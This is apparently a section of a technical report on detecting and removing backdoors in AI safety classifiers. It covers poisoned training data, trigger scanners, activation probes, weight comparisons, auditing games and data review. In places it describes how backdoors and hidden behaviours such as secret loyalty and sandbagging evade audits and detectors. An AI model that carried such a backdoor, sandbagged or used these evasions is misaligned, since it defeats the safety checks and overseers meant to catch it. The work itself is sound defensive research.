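Choudhary and colleagues studied networks closer to those in ordinary use. They hid backdoors in trained image classifiers by editing the weights directly and covering the changes with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Three published detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing.

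The proof in that work compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original with similar noise added, and shows that telling them apart is as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe is infeasible to solve. A company that had kept the original weights could still see that someone had changed them. The backdoored networks also lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a company with a record of earlier results might notice.

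The July 2026 result by Bogdanov and colleagues holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning that the probability distributions of honest and backdoored networks almost coincide, so any tester has only a small advantage in telling them apart. If the first layer compresses n input values into m, that advantage is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The attacker changes only how the random numbers in the first layer are generated.

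The theorem covers networks whose first layer is random and never trained, whose inputs are whole numbers, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The key also lets its owner take any input and produce a distant one that gets nearly the same output, which is a different power from the one discussed so far. If the classifier flags a harmful request, it would also flag the distant input produced from it, because the two would get nearly the same score. This power therefore offers no obvious way past a safety classifier.

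### Recognising the trigger when someone uses it

Testers examine a finished classifier to find out whether it contains a backdoor. A company can instead check whether each incoming request is activating one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this kind of detection is possible. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

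"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks an ordinary function f, which labels inputs 0 or 1, and a distribution of inputs. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender has the function's full description and can test it on more random inputs.

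With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible chance of being right is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Θ means "up to a constant factor". ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which explains the paper, describes the VC dimension of a neural network as similar to its number of parameters. A defender of a neural network can therefore win almost every time if the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes is far smaller than 1 divided by the number of parameters.

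The defender trains several new models, each on a small random sample of the suspect model's answers. The samples are unlikely to include any answer that the backdoor changed, so the new models learn the ordinary behaviour. If most of them disagree with the suspect model about an incoming request, the defender treats the request as a trigger.

For a network with eight billion parameters, the backdoor would have to change far fewer than one input in eight billion. A backdoor that responds only to one random password easily meets this condition. Its narrow trigger makes it hard to find by testing in advance but, in principle, easier to recognise in use. A company might try a rough version of this by training some small classifiers on the main classifier's verdicts on ordinary traffic and reviewing the requests on which the classifiers disagree. The paper contains proofs but no experiments on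 real classifiers, so it is unclear how many false alarms this would produce.

The game favours the defender by assuming that the trigger comes from the ordinary distribution of inputs and that the attacker doesn't choose it. ARC explains that if the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would generally do no better than chance. An insider chooses the trigger, and a request with a long password attached doesn't look like ordinary traffic, so the new models could make errors on it that are unrelated to the backdoor.

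Limited computing power is the other obstacle. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can beat chance at detecting backdoors in Boolean circuits of practical size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The assumptions include an efficient form of the obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues use. Backdoors this hard to detect require deliberate construction that poisoning could hardly achieve. Christiano and colleagues also give a defence for decision trees, which works when all inputs are equally likely and takes no longer than running the tree once. ARC adds that information about how a model was trained may make detection feasible even where the finished model shows no sign of a backdoor.

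### Objections

Because real testers adapt, live red-teaming may well catch more leaky backdoors than the fixed test sets that Bowers and colleagues used. But until the classifier leaks information about its triggers, a clever tester has the same odds of finding one as a random tester. Srivastava proves that when every input has the same small chance ε of being a trigger and a miss reveals nothing about the other inputs, m queries find a trigger with probability at most m·ε, whatever strategy the tester follows.

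Experiments on a different kind of planted behaviour give some support for this. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes language models trained to favour a particular person or organisation, the "principal", under certain conditions. Auditors using five fixed black-box techniques never detected the behaviour unless they knew who the principal was, even when they knew the condition that activated it. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did no better without knowing the principal, because the behaviour never appeared in its conversations.

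When Petri was given the principal's name, its conversations activated the behaviour in 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. But one untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. A safety classifier's errors are easier to judge than loyalty, so false positives like these may matter less here.

#### Calibrating testers with planted backdoors

A company can measure how often its testers notice a backdoor by training a set of classifiers, some clean and some backdoored in known ways, and giving them to testers who don't know which are which. The measured pass rates would replace the invented ones in the Bayesian example. The results would also show whether people notice the leakage, a question Bowers and colleagues left open.

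Researchers have already run exercises of this kind on other models. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team trained two similar models, one of them on data with hidden harmful behaviour, and a second team tried to identify the compromised one. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour so that researchers can compare auditing methods on the same targets. It also describes an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective trained into a model.

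The benchmark in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* covers several attack methods, including a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A calibration exercise should therefore score flagging a poisoned classifier separately from finding its backdoor, since a tester who reports that something seems wrong gives the company a reason to investigate even without finding the trigger.

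Small exercises give very rough estimates of detection rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately underperform. With only ten models and one team of auditors, the researchers could not estimate detection rates, and they could not repeat the exercise because the team was no longer blind to the answers. If testers missed all of ten planted backdoors, their true detection rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it was above 90%, they would have to find all of 29 planted backdoors. At 1,736 hours each, the length of Anthropic's 2026 campaign, that would take about 50,000 hours. Automated testers would cost less and could start each test with no memory of earlier answers, but in the sandbagging study people were still better at detection.

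The planted classifiers must also look like the clean ones in every respect except the backdoor. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used only queries to examine medical prediction models, some of which had flaws added by the researchers. They hid the code that produced the flaws, shortened error messages that might have exposed it, and checked that all 32 flawed models answered in the same format as their clean versions. A slow response or a version name could similarly tip off a red-teamer.

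The main limit is that a detection rate applies only to the kinds of backdoor the company planted. Testers who find 80% of backdoors with short triggers and obvious leakage may still find none with long passwords and near-misses. An insider who knows which kinds the company uses for calibration can choose another. For an exact backdoor with a random password, the guessing bound already gives the answer, so the exercise would only confirm it at great expense. Calibration is most useful when a backdoor leaks a little and nobody knows whether a person would notice.

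#### Other safeguards, logs and confirmation

The system's other layers may still stop a request that gets past the classifier. This would reduce the harm but also make the backdoor harder to discover by testing the complete system, because a tester who happened to type the trigger might see the request blocked anyway. A company that wants evidence about the classifier's integrity should therefore also test the classifier by itself, even though tests of the complete system better measure what an attacker can obtain.

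An attacker also risks discovery by using the trigger, because the company may keep a record of what users send. The backdoor reduces this risk, since a company would normally look first at requests that the classifier flagged. But the company can run its stored traffic through another classifier later. The attacker cannot withdraw a request already in the logs, and someone who needs many answers has to send the trigger many times. If each use independently had a 1% chance of leading to a review (another invented figure), 50 uses would have about a 39% chance of leading to at least one.

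One such log review could be enough to expose a fixed password. The reviewer would see the whole trigger and could add it to a blocklist, though other users who saw it could also copy it. With the signature construction, nobody could use a logged trigger to make new ones, so the poisoner's backdoor is much more fragile in this respect than the theoretical kind. However, the log contains the trigger only after the attacker has used it, and perhaps after the attacker has received the answer.

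A tester can easily check a suspected trigger by attaching it to ten varied harmful requests that the classifier normally flags. If an ordinary string got each request through 5% of the time, independently, all ten would pass by chance about once in ten trillion trials. A strong prompt injection might also get all ten through, so the tester should then change a few characters of the suspected trigger. An ordinary injection would probably work as well as before, while a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger would stop working. Running the same requests on a classifier trained from a separate dataset would also help distinguish the two.

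Checking a suspected trigger takes a few dozen queries, while guessing an unknown one would take an astronomical number. The checks are useful only to someone who already has a candidate, which is likely to come from a log, a training data file or a colleague who reports something odd.

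## What access to activations and weights adds

A developer who holds a classifier's weights can read its internal activations on any input and compare the classifier with its base model. Researchers have used this kind of access to find backdoors in language models without knowing the trigger. But in the studies described below, they did not test their methods on safety classifiers, and most of the methods need something a classifier lacks, such as free-text answers. In principle, an attacker who builds the network can also hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights.

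### Getting a model to reproduce its poisoned data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoid searching through all possible strings. Their scanner gets the suspect model to reproduce parts of its training data and looks for the trigger there. Language models memorise some of what they train on, and the team's backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scan has four steps:

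1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and score each one as a possible trigger.
4. Add the ten best candidates to a set of simple prompts, and flag the model if any candidate changes its answers enough.

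The score for a candidate x is an average over a few prompts of

L(x) = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence

The Greek letters are weights, and a low score marks a likely trigger. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the backdoored models processed triggers almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

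Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 41 models differ in size, fine-tuning method and random seed, but they all have the same trigger and planted behaviour, so the result may not generalise to others. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The last step measured either the similarity of the answers or the number of security flaws in the code, depending on the behaviour, so someone had to decide beforehand what kind of change to measure.

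If a scanner missed 5 in 41 backdoored classifiers and passed every clean one, a clean scan would reduce a 1% probability of a backdoor to about 0.12%. That would be much better evidence of integrity than a passed red-teaming campaign. It is unclear whether a scanner could come near those rates on classifiers.

Even on language models, the first step does not always produce the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes sampling 512 unprompted outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one output concerned Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B the same trigger and hostile sentence the Microsoft team used. They sampled 2,000 outputs and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much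 more often each appeared there than in the base model's outputs, and the trigger came 2,950th. They ran only the sampling step and ranked single tokens, so the complete scanner might have done better. But the Microsoft team also had its lowest detection rate, 4 of 6, on a Qwen-family model, and the main classifier in the April 2026 study is a Qwen model.

The first step is even harder with a classifier. If developers train it only to produce a label, and not to write requests, it may never reproduce the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that gets a poisoned model to state its own trigger, but this also assumes a model that writes text.

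The score also loses much of its value. Let s be the probability that the classifier assigns to the label "harmful". Its entropy is

−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

Entropy is close to zero whether the classifier confidently flags or confidently passes a request, so the entropy term would hardly distinguish a trigger from any other text. For a request that the classifier normally flags, the divergence term is ln s times a constant, which any tester who sees scores can calculate without the weights. Only the attention term needs the classifier's internals. It might still work, because a triggered classifier ignores the request much as the Microsoft team's models ignored the prompt, but nobody seems to have checked. The developer would also have to replace the scanner's simple questions with harmful requests that the classifier normally flags.

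The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues often needs only part of the trigger, but they acknowledge that an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore near matches, much as training on near-miss examples teaches it to do. They did not test this. A random 20-character password may also take more than ten tokens, in which case none of the scanner's candidates would contain all of it.

Abad and colleagues found in their review that researchers almost never tested their defences against attackers who knew about them. They also tried some of the defences on harder datasets and against stealthier, adaptive attacks, and got substantially worse results than the published ones. Their experiments used image classifiers, so the size of the drop may not apply to text.

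### Recognising a triggered request from activations

A developer can also monitor activations while the classifier is in use, looking for signs that a request has activated a backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, language models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. They took a model's activations on simple pairs of statements about good and bad behaviour, and calculated

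v = (average activation for one kind) − (average activation for the other)

The position of a new prompt's activations along v then accurately predicted whether the model was about to misbehave. The method required only a rough idea of what misbehaviour would look like, not knowledge of the trigger.

This probe did much worse on a wider range of backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt it with 50 yes-or-no questions and tried it on six newer models. Versions of the probe had an average AUROC between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is also unclear what the probe would measure in a safety classifier. A classifier trained on poisoned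 labels has learned that requests with the trigger count as harmless, and it may have no internal signal that anything is wrong.

The team's own method looks for internal features that several backdoors have in common. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each number is more likely to stand for one recognisable feature. For each feature i, the team ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the original, and calculated

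Δ_i = average of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the original)

In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten with the largest shifts for at least two of three backdoors, which had different triggers and behaviours. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so this overlap is very unlikely to be chance. But the shifts were measured against the original model, and fine-tuning on clean data might shift some of the same features.

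Mahmoud and colleagues tested detection by training a small classifier on the features of one backdoor and applying it unchanged to the others. The average AUROC was 0.81 for the best model and 0.60 for the worst. On Qwen3-32B, the classifier did slightly worse than one version of the older probe. Single features scored up to 0.87, but a developer would presumably need triggered examples to know which feature to pick.

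An AUROC of 0.8 is too low for screening traffic. If the scores of triggered and clean requests followed normal curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean requests would catch only about 13% of the triggered ones. A service with a million requests a day would have about 10,000 false alarms to review each day. The method might be more useful for ranking old logs once a company suspects a backdoor.

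Detection is much easier for someone who knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a paper from the French research institute Inria, studied models that switched language after a fixed sequence of tokens and found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, so suppressing them may leave the backdoor working.

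One backdoor that Mahmoud and colleagues studied is fairly close to a backdoor in a safety classifier, because it made a model mislabel the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one of the five shared features cut the backdoor's success rate by 96%, and amplifying another made the model give the attacker's label on 89% of clean prompts. The second result is less impressive than it looks, since pushing activations along the old probe's direction produced that label on every clean prompt. With so few possible labels, many kinds of interference can flip the answer. When the team installed the backdoor by editing weights directly, suppressing the best feature reduced its success by only 42%.

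A developer could apply the idea by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the classifier and looking for the same internal change in real requests. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They measured how adding a trigger to a prompt changed a model's activations, averaged the change over 50 prompts, and compared the averages for different triggers. All the triggers made the model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers on, the averages for triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.6 to 0.8 between a trigger word and a writing style or sentence structure.

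The method assumes the defender knows what the attacker wants, which is reasonable for a safety classifier. But the similarity could come partly from the similar outputs, as Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge, and in a classifier every successful trigger leads to the same output.

Ordinary harmless requests lead to that output too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger made harmful prompts resemble harmless ones inside the model. If classifiers behave the same way, a triggered request looks most like a harmless one in the later layers, which are also where different backdoors look most alike. The early layers might show the difference more clearly, but the effects of different triggers had less in common there. The success of this approach probably depends on whether any layer of a safety classifier shows a change that is both shared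 by backdoors and absent from harmless requests. Measuring this would take fairly few resources.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The internal changes that backdoors share may be more useful for removing backdoors than for detecting them. Iwahana and colleagues planted a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger in a model that might already contain an unknown one. They then trained the model to ignore the dummy trigger, which substantially weakened the unknown backdoor as well. The main experiments used 200 examples for each stage.

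*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one backdoor can remove another, but not always. The team planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French, while training on clean text for the same number of steps did not. But the two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence kept working almost every time after the team removed a backdoor of another kind. A safety classifier's backdoor also produces a fixed output, but that output is a label with a meaning, so it is hard to predict whether removing a different backdoor would remove it too.

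Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared features during fine-tuning to make it harder for a backdoor to form. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of the mislabelling backdoor fell from 100% to 9%, but for one backdoor in a smaller Gemma model it only fell from 32% to 29%. A company that routinely took such precautions could reduce the risk without learning that someone had altered its data, which would leave the insider in place for the next training run. The company would also have to check that blocking the features did not make the classifier less robust, because some of them might help it recognise harmful requests.

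### Comparing the classifier with its base model

A company that fine-tunes its own classifier has the original base model, so it can see exactly which weights changed. For a weight matrix W, the change is

ΔW = W_classifier − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The second expression is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate parts, the largest first. Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, the matching u is what the matrix now adds to its output when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. A developer can translate each u into a ranked list of words. If someone has trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these lists.

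Petrowitsch and colleagues tested methods for finding five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5-4B. Three had a fixed trigger, and two responded to the subject of the prompt. The team trained one backdoor in two ways and also made a version of each that was meant to be harder to find, giving 12 tests. Their best method translated the weight changes into words by estimating how each change affects the model's final output. In 11 of the 12 tests, it ranked a word related to the planted behaviour among the first ten. The score depends on knowing which word to look for, which a real auditor would not know, and the team describes it as a way to compare methods, not a detector.

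The backdoor most relevant to a safety classifier made the model comply with harmful requests when a rare word was present. The team also trained a control model to refuse all the same prompts, even when they contained the rare word. Words about refusal and harm ranked high for both models, and when the team used LoRA, no method distinguished the backdoored model from the control. A constitutional classifier would probably cause the same confusion. Its fine-tuning is meant to change how the model treats harmful content, so words about harm would top the list whether or not someone had poisoned the data.

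The base model is therefore a poor reference, even though it is clean. A better reference would be a classifier trained for the same task on data that the suspected insider could not access. The two classifiers would still differ in many ways unrelated to poisoning, so a developer would have to compare several pairs of clean classifiers to learn how large those differences usually are.

Looking for the trigger instead of the behaviour may suit classifiers better. Petrowitsch and colleagues examined the matrices that read a layer's input and ranked every token by how closely its activations matched the patterns those matrices had learned to respond to during fine-tuning. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, the trigger ranked first with both training methods. For the two other fixed triggers, it ranked 112th and 811th, behind words from the planted behaviour. Where the method worked, the trigger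 also ranked high in the controls, so a high rank shows only that the model learned to detect the word. That would still help a company that suspects tampering, since a strange word with no good reason to be in the training data deserves investigation. A long random password would be harder to spot because it is split into many short tokens, each of which may rank low.

The share of poisoned data is a more serious problem. The backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments, whereas the classifier's 32 poisoned examples made up 0.1% of its largest training set. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test shares below 20%. They warn that at low shares, the largest parts of ΔW would mostly reflect legitimate training, and the backdoor could be in smaller parts that they did not examine.

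LoRA may make this problem more manageable, because it limits ΔW to at most r nonzero parts, where r is the shared dimension of its two small matrices. When r is 16, a developer could examine all 16 parts of each ΔW, instead of only the four largest that the team used. But with so little poison, the backdoor may be mixed with ordinary changes rather than isolated in its own part. LoRA also usually leaves token embeddings unchanged, which rules out the comparison that won the 2024 trigger-finding competition.

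Unlike most researchers in this field, Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested attackers who try to avoid detection. Each method failed against one kind of evasion:

- They added a penalty during training whenever the model gave the planted behaviour's words more than a tiny probability on clean prompts. A method that compares the two models' word probabilities on ordinary text had ranked "whale" first, but now ranked the best whale-related word 8,582nd. The weight comparison was unaffected.
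- They reordered and rescaled the network's hidden units without changing what it computes. The best weight comparison now ranked the whale-related words 101st instead of first, while the methods based on activations and word probabilities were unaffected.
- They trained only the matrices that read a layer's input, leaving those that write its output as they were. The weight comparison then ranked the words 261st, and the other methods did as well as before or better.

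All these evasions require control of the training process or the finished weights, which the insider in the classifier study does not have, so a weight comparison may be more dependable against a poisoner than against an outside supplier. A poisoner can still use near-misses, as the team did in its two subject-triggered backdoors. In the versions without the penalty, the best method still ranked the planted behaviour 4th for one backdoor and 20th for the other.

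### Auditing games

The studies so far compare methods, usually applied by the people who developed them. Auditing games, the exercises with planted behaviours described earlier, also test the people who use the methods. In one that Anthropic published in March 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its answers.

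This result fits the view that access matters, but it can't show how much. Only one team had restricted access, and it may have differed from the others in skill or luck. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. Searching the training data was one of the techniques that worked, so the result is weak evidence of what the weights alone would have added.

*AuditBench* better separates the effects of access and skill because it gives the same automated investigator different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model. This result does not show that a developer can find a backdoor's exact trigger without the weights. The benchmark's planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, tend to show up in conversation if someone asks the right questions, but such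 questions would not reveal a backdoor that needs an exact trigger.

Work by Qin, Hua and colleagues bears more directly on the search for a trigger. They assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor does, which is true of a safety classifier, and used the model's internals to work out what activates it. They succeeded with simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. They also considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, and excluded arbitrary strings, such as a random password.

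The calibration exercise described earlier could also show a company how much its access to the weights helps, if investigators had the weights for some classifiers and only scores for others. Randomly assigning classifiers to these two conditions would separate the effect of access from differences in skill, and a fixed time limit would keep the effort equal. Investigators should not see the training data in either condition, because anyone who can search it may find the poisoned examples without looking at the weights.

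## Checking and protecting the training data

An outside tester has to guess the trigger, but anyone who opens the training data can read it, because every poisoned example contains it in plain text. Each example also labels a harmful request "harmless", an error that a reader can check. A backdoor that hardly shows in the classifier's behaviour may therefore be fairly easy to find in the data.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, compared querying a fine-tuned model with reading its training data as ways to detect an attack. They had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, audit fine-tuned models and give each a risk score from 0 to 10. Eight of the models came from known kinds of attack and five from harmless fine-tuning. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an auditor that could only query the models caught 1.4% of the attacks. An auditor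 that could only read training examples caught 23.1%, and one with every tool caught 56.2%. In one case the auditor identified a backdoor's trigger and reported that adding it to a request made the model ignore its safety training.

These rates are rough because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a false alarm rate of 1% means a single audit. But the test was also harder than the classifier case in one respect, because Egler and colleagues chose attacks whose training examples looked harmless individually, whereas a harmful request labelled "harmless" is obviously mislabelled.

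### What a random sample reveals

The earlier estimates of what random review would catch were for samples of only a hundred examples. If the reviewer recognises every poisoned example on sight, reading r of N examples finds at least one of k poisoned ones with a probability of about

1 − (1 − r/N)^k

The table applies this to the largest training set in the classifier study, which had about 33,000 examples before poisoning.

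| Examples read | Chance of finding one of 32 poisoned examples | Chance of finding one of 256 poisoned examples, with 256 near-misses also added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Number needed for a 95% chance | about 2,950 | about 390 |

Reviewing 390 examples at 30 seconds each takes a little over three hours, so an insider who adds near-misses is much more likely to be caught by data review. The other way to reduce leakage, using ordinary prompt injections, doesn't add this risk because it requires no extra poison.

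Random review also takes more work as the dataset grows. A reviewer must read about 9% of the data, whatever its size, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 32 poisoned examples. In a dataset of a million examples, that is about 89,000.

A company can improve these odds by reading only examples labelled "harmless", since the poisoned examples have that label. If half of the 33,000 examples are labelled harmless, reading 1,000 of those raises the chance of finding a poisoned example from 63% to about 86%. A company could also read the whole set. At 30 seconds an example, this would take about 275 hours, less than a sixth of the time testers spent attacking Anthropic's 2026 system.

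The assumption that reviewers recognise poison on sight is the weak point. A tired reader may skim past a wrong label, and a reviewer who notices only half of the poisoned examples has to read twice as many examples for the same chance of catching one. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret changes, recommends planting known bad samples to check that data filters still catch them. A company can measure how many its human reviewers catch in the same way, provided someone removes the planted examples before training.

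### Checking every example

Bowers and colleagues left exhaustive automated review to later work, but results on other datasets suggest it would work well against a conspicuous trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a published dataset whose backdoor trigger was a made-up word. One compared how often each word appeared in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. The other was a language model that looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and then removed every example that matched them. Both caught all the poisoned examples. The word filter flagged no clean examples, while the language model removed 6% of them.

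A false alarm rate of 6% would be manageable for a classifier's dataset. With 33,000 examples, it would mean checking about 2,000 by hand, which would take about 17 hours. The first step of the language model's search is a bigger concern because it might miss the theme it is meant to find. If only 0.1% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 examples contains one poisoned example on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

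In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for signs of concern. It found poisoned conversations where black-box auditors without inside knowledge had found nothing, but its precision (the share of its top-rated conversations that were poisoned) fell as they diluted the poison to about 3%. The poison in the classifier's training data was about thirty times rarer than that. In one attack studied by Egler and colleagues, 1% of the data was bad, and their auditor caught it only after other models had summarised every example in the dataset. An automated reviewer should therefore read the whole dataset, which is cheap for 33,000 short requests.

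Small datasets also favour the defender because an attacker has to poison a larger share of the data to get enough past a filter. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that, for a hypothetical model pretrained on 100 trillion tokens with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need to supply 287 million tokens, about 0.0003% of the total. For a classifier, an insider who wanted to get 32 poisoned examples past a filter that removes 99% of them would have to add about 3,200, almost a tenth of the size of the whole clean dataset. This assumes that the filter misses examples at random. Since all the poisoned examples share a trigger, a filter that misses one may well miss them all.

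#### Relabelling

A second model can label every example without seeing the existing labels, and a person can then read the examples where its labels differ from the existing ones. This can catch the wrong labels that make the backdoor work. But the study's trigger was an instruction not to flag the request, and a language model might obey it while relabelling. Egler and colleagues raise the same worry about their auditor, although their attempts to distract it failed. One precaution is to label each example several times with different parts of the text removed, because a poisoned request becomes plainly harmful once the trigger is gone.

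Synthetic data allow an even simpler check, because the rule used to generate each query determines its label. If the generating program stores the rule with the query, software can confirm that the rule and the label agree without judging the content. An insider who changed a label would also have to falsify the stored rule, and one who added examples would have to invent a rule for each. No published study appears to have tried either kind of check on a poisoned classifier dataset.

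#### Repeated strings

The pipeline behind the study's data already removes near-duplicates, but this would probably not catch the poisoned examples, because they contain different requests and share only the trigger. A company would have to search for shorter strings that recur in otherwise unrelated examples. Two random 20-character strings practically never match, so a password that appears even twice is worth investigating.

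Legitimate data also contain repeated text, such as the templates developers use to imitate known attacks, but the labels help distinguish it from a trigger. Bowers and colleagues put their injection templates into equal shares of harmful and harmless examples, while the complete trigger appeared only in examples labelled "harmless". When the data include near-misses, the trigger's opening words appear under both labels, but the password still appears only under "harmless".

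The search fails if the trigger isn't a fixed string. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers based on topics, long templates and language cues, and suggests thinking of a trigger as a pattern. An insider could choose one of these to avoid a string search, but testers and ordinary users would then be more likely to activate the backdoor by accident, as happened with the presidents' names in ToxScreen.

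### Records, signatures and trusted copies

Official guidance puts much of its weight on knowing where data came from and who changed it. The fullest example is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that an organisation:

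- sign the original dataset cryptographically and have each person sign the changes they make;
- keep the history in a ledger that people can add to but not edit;
- store a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file;
- verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails.

It refers readers to frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for risk assessment. A second government-backed document, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), also calls for continuous tracking and validation of training data, mainly because developers collect so much of it from the open web.

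Signatures and hashes can show that nobody has altered the data since a particular person signed it, but not that the data was clean when signed. An insider with permission to edit the dataset can sign a poisoned version, and every later check will pass. If someone finds a poisoned example, the record of signed changes identifies the account that added it and everything else that account changed, which may deter insiders who know they can be traced.

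Version control protects the data better if somebody reads the changes. Software teams routinely have a second person approve each edit to the code, and that reviewer sees only what is new. If an insider submits 32 poisoned examples as a separate change, the reviewer sees all 32, so the odds in the table no longer apply. If the insider hides them in a batch of 33,000 newly generated examples, the reviewer can again check only a sample. A company could prevent this by having the generating program sign its output immediately, so that any later edit appears as a small, separate change. Bowers and colleagues name version-control review as a possible defence, but no published test shows how often reviewers would catch this kind of poison.

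In a related study, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 people with AI assistance looked for deliberate sabotage in records of research projects and missed some of it. The sabotage could be a bug that shifted the results, a poor choice of experiment or a selective report. These are harder to judge than a training example that labels a request for help with a pathogen "harmless", since honest researchers also make poor choices. The result is a stronger warning about reviewing the code that generates the data than about reading the data.

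Good records also help after training. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a way to find biased content in a fine-tuned model by comparing its output with its base model's. An auditor using this method could not tell planted words from those introduced by legitimate training without knowing which tasks the developers had trained the model on.

If a company suspects tampering, it can retrain the classifier from a copy of the data that predates the suspect's access. This is affordable for a small classifier. The older copy will lack examples of recent attacks, so the new classifier may be less robust until the company has checked the later data and put it back. The company also has to know when the tampering began, because training on a copy made after that date will reproduce the backdoor. Nobody seems to have tested this as a response to classifier poisoning, but the logic is simple, so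 the main uncertainty is whether companies keep suitable copies.

NSA and its partners recommended adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later, and those of the classifier study, suggest that this would help little.

The same guidance also suggests training several models and letting them vote, since poison may affect only some of them. This suggestion fits the newer evidence better, though it too is untested. If a company split the data at random into four parts and trained a classifier on each, 32 poisoned examples would leave about eight in each part, which in the study was too few to install a backdoor reliably. An insider who knew about the split could add 128 instead, but that would raise the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100 examples from 9%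 to about 32%. Each classifier would also learn from less data and might be weaker.

### Who can change the data

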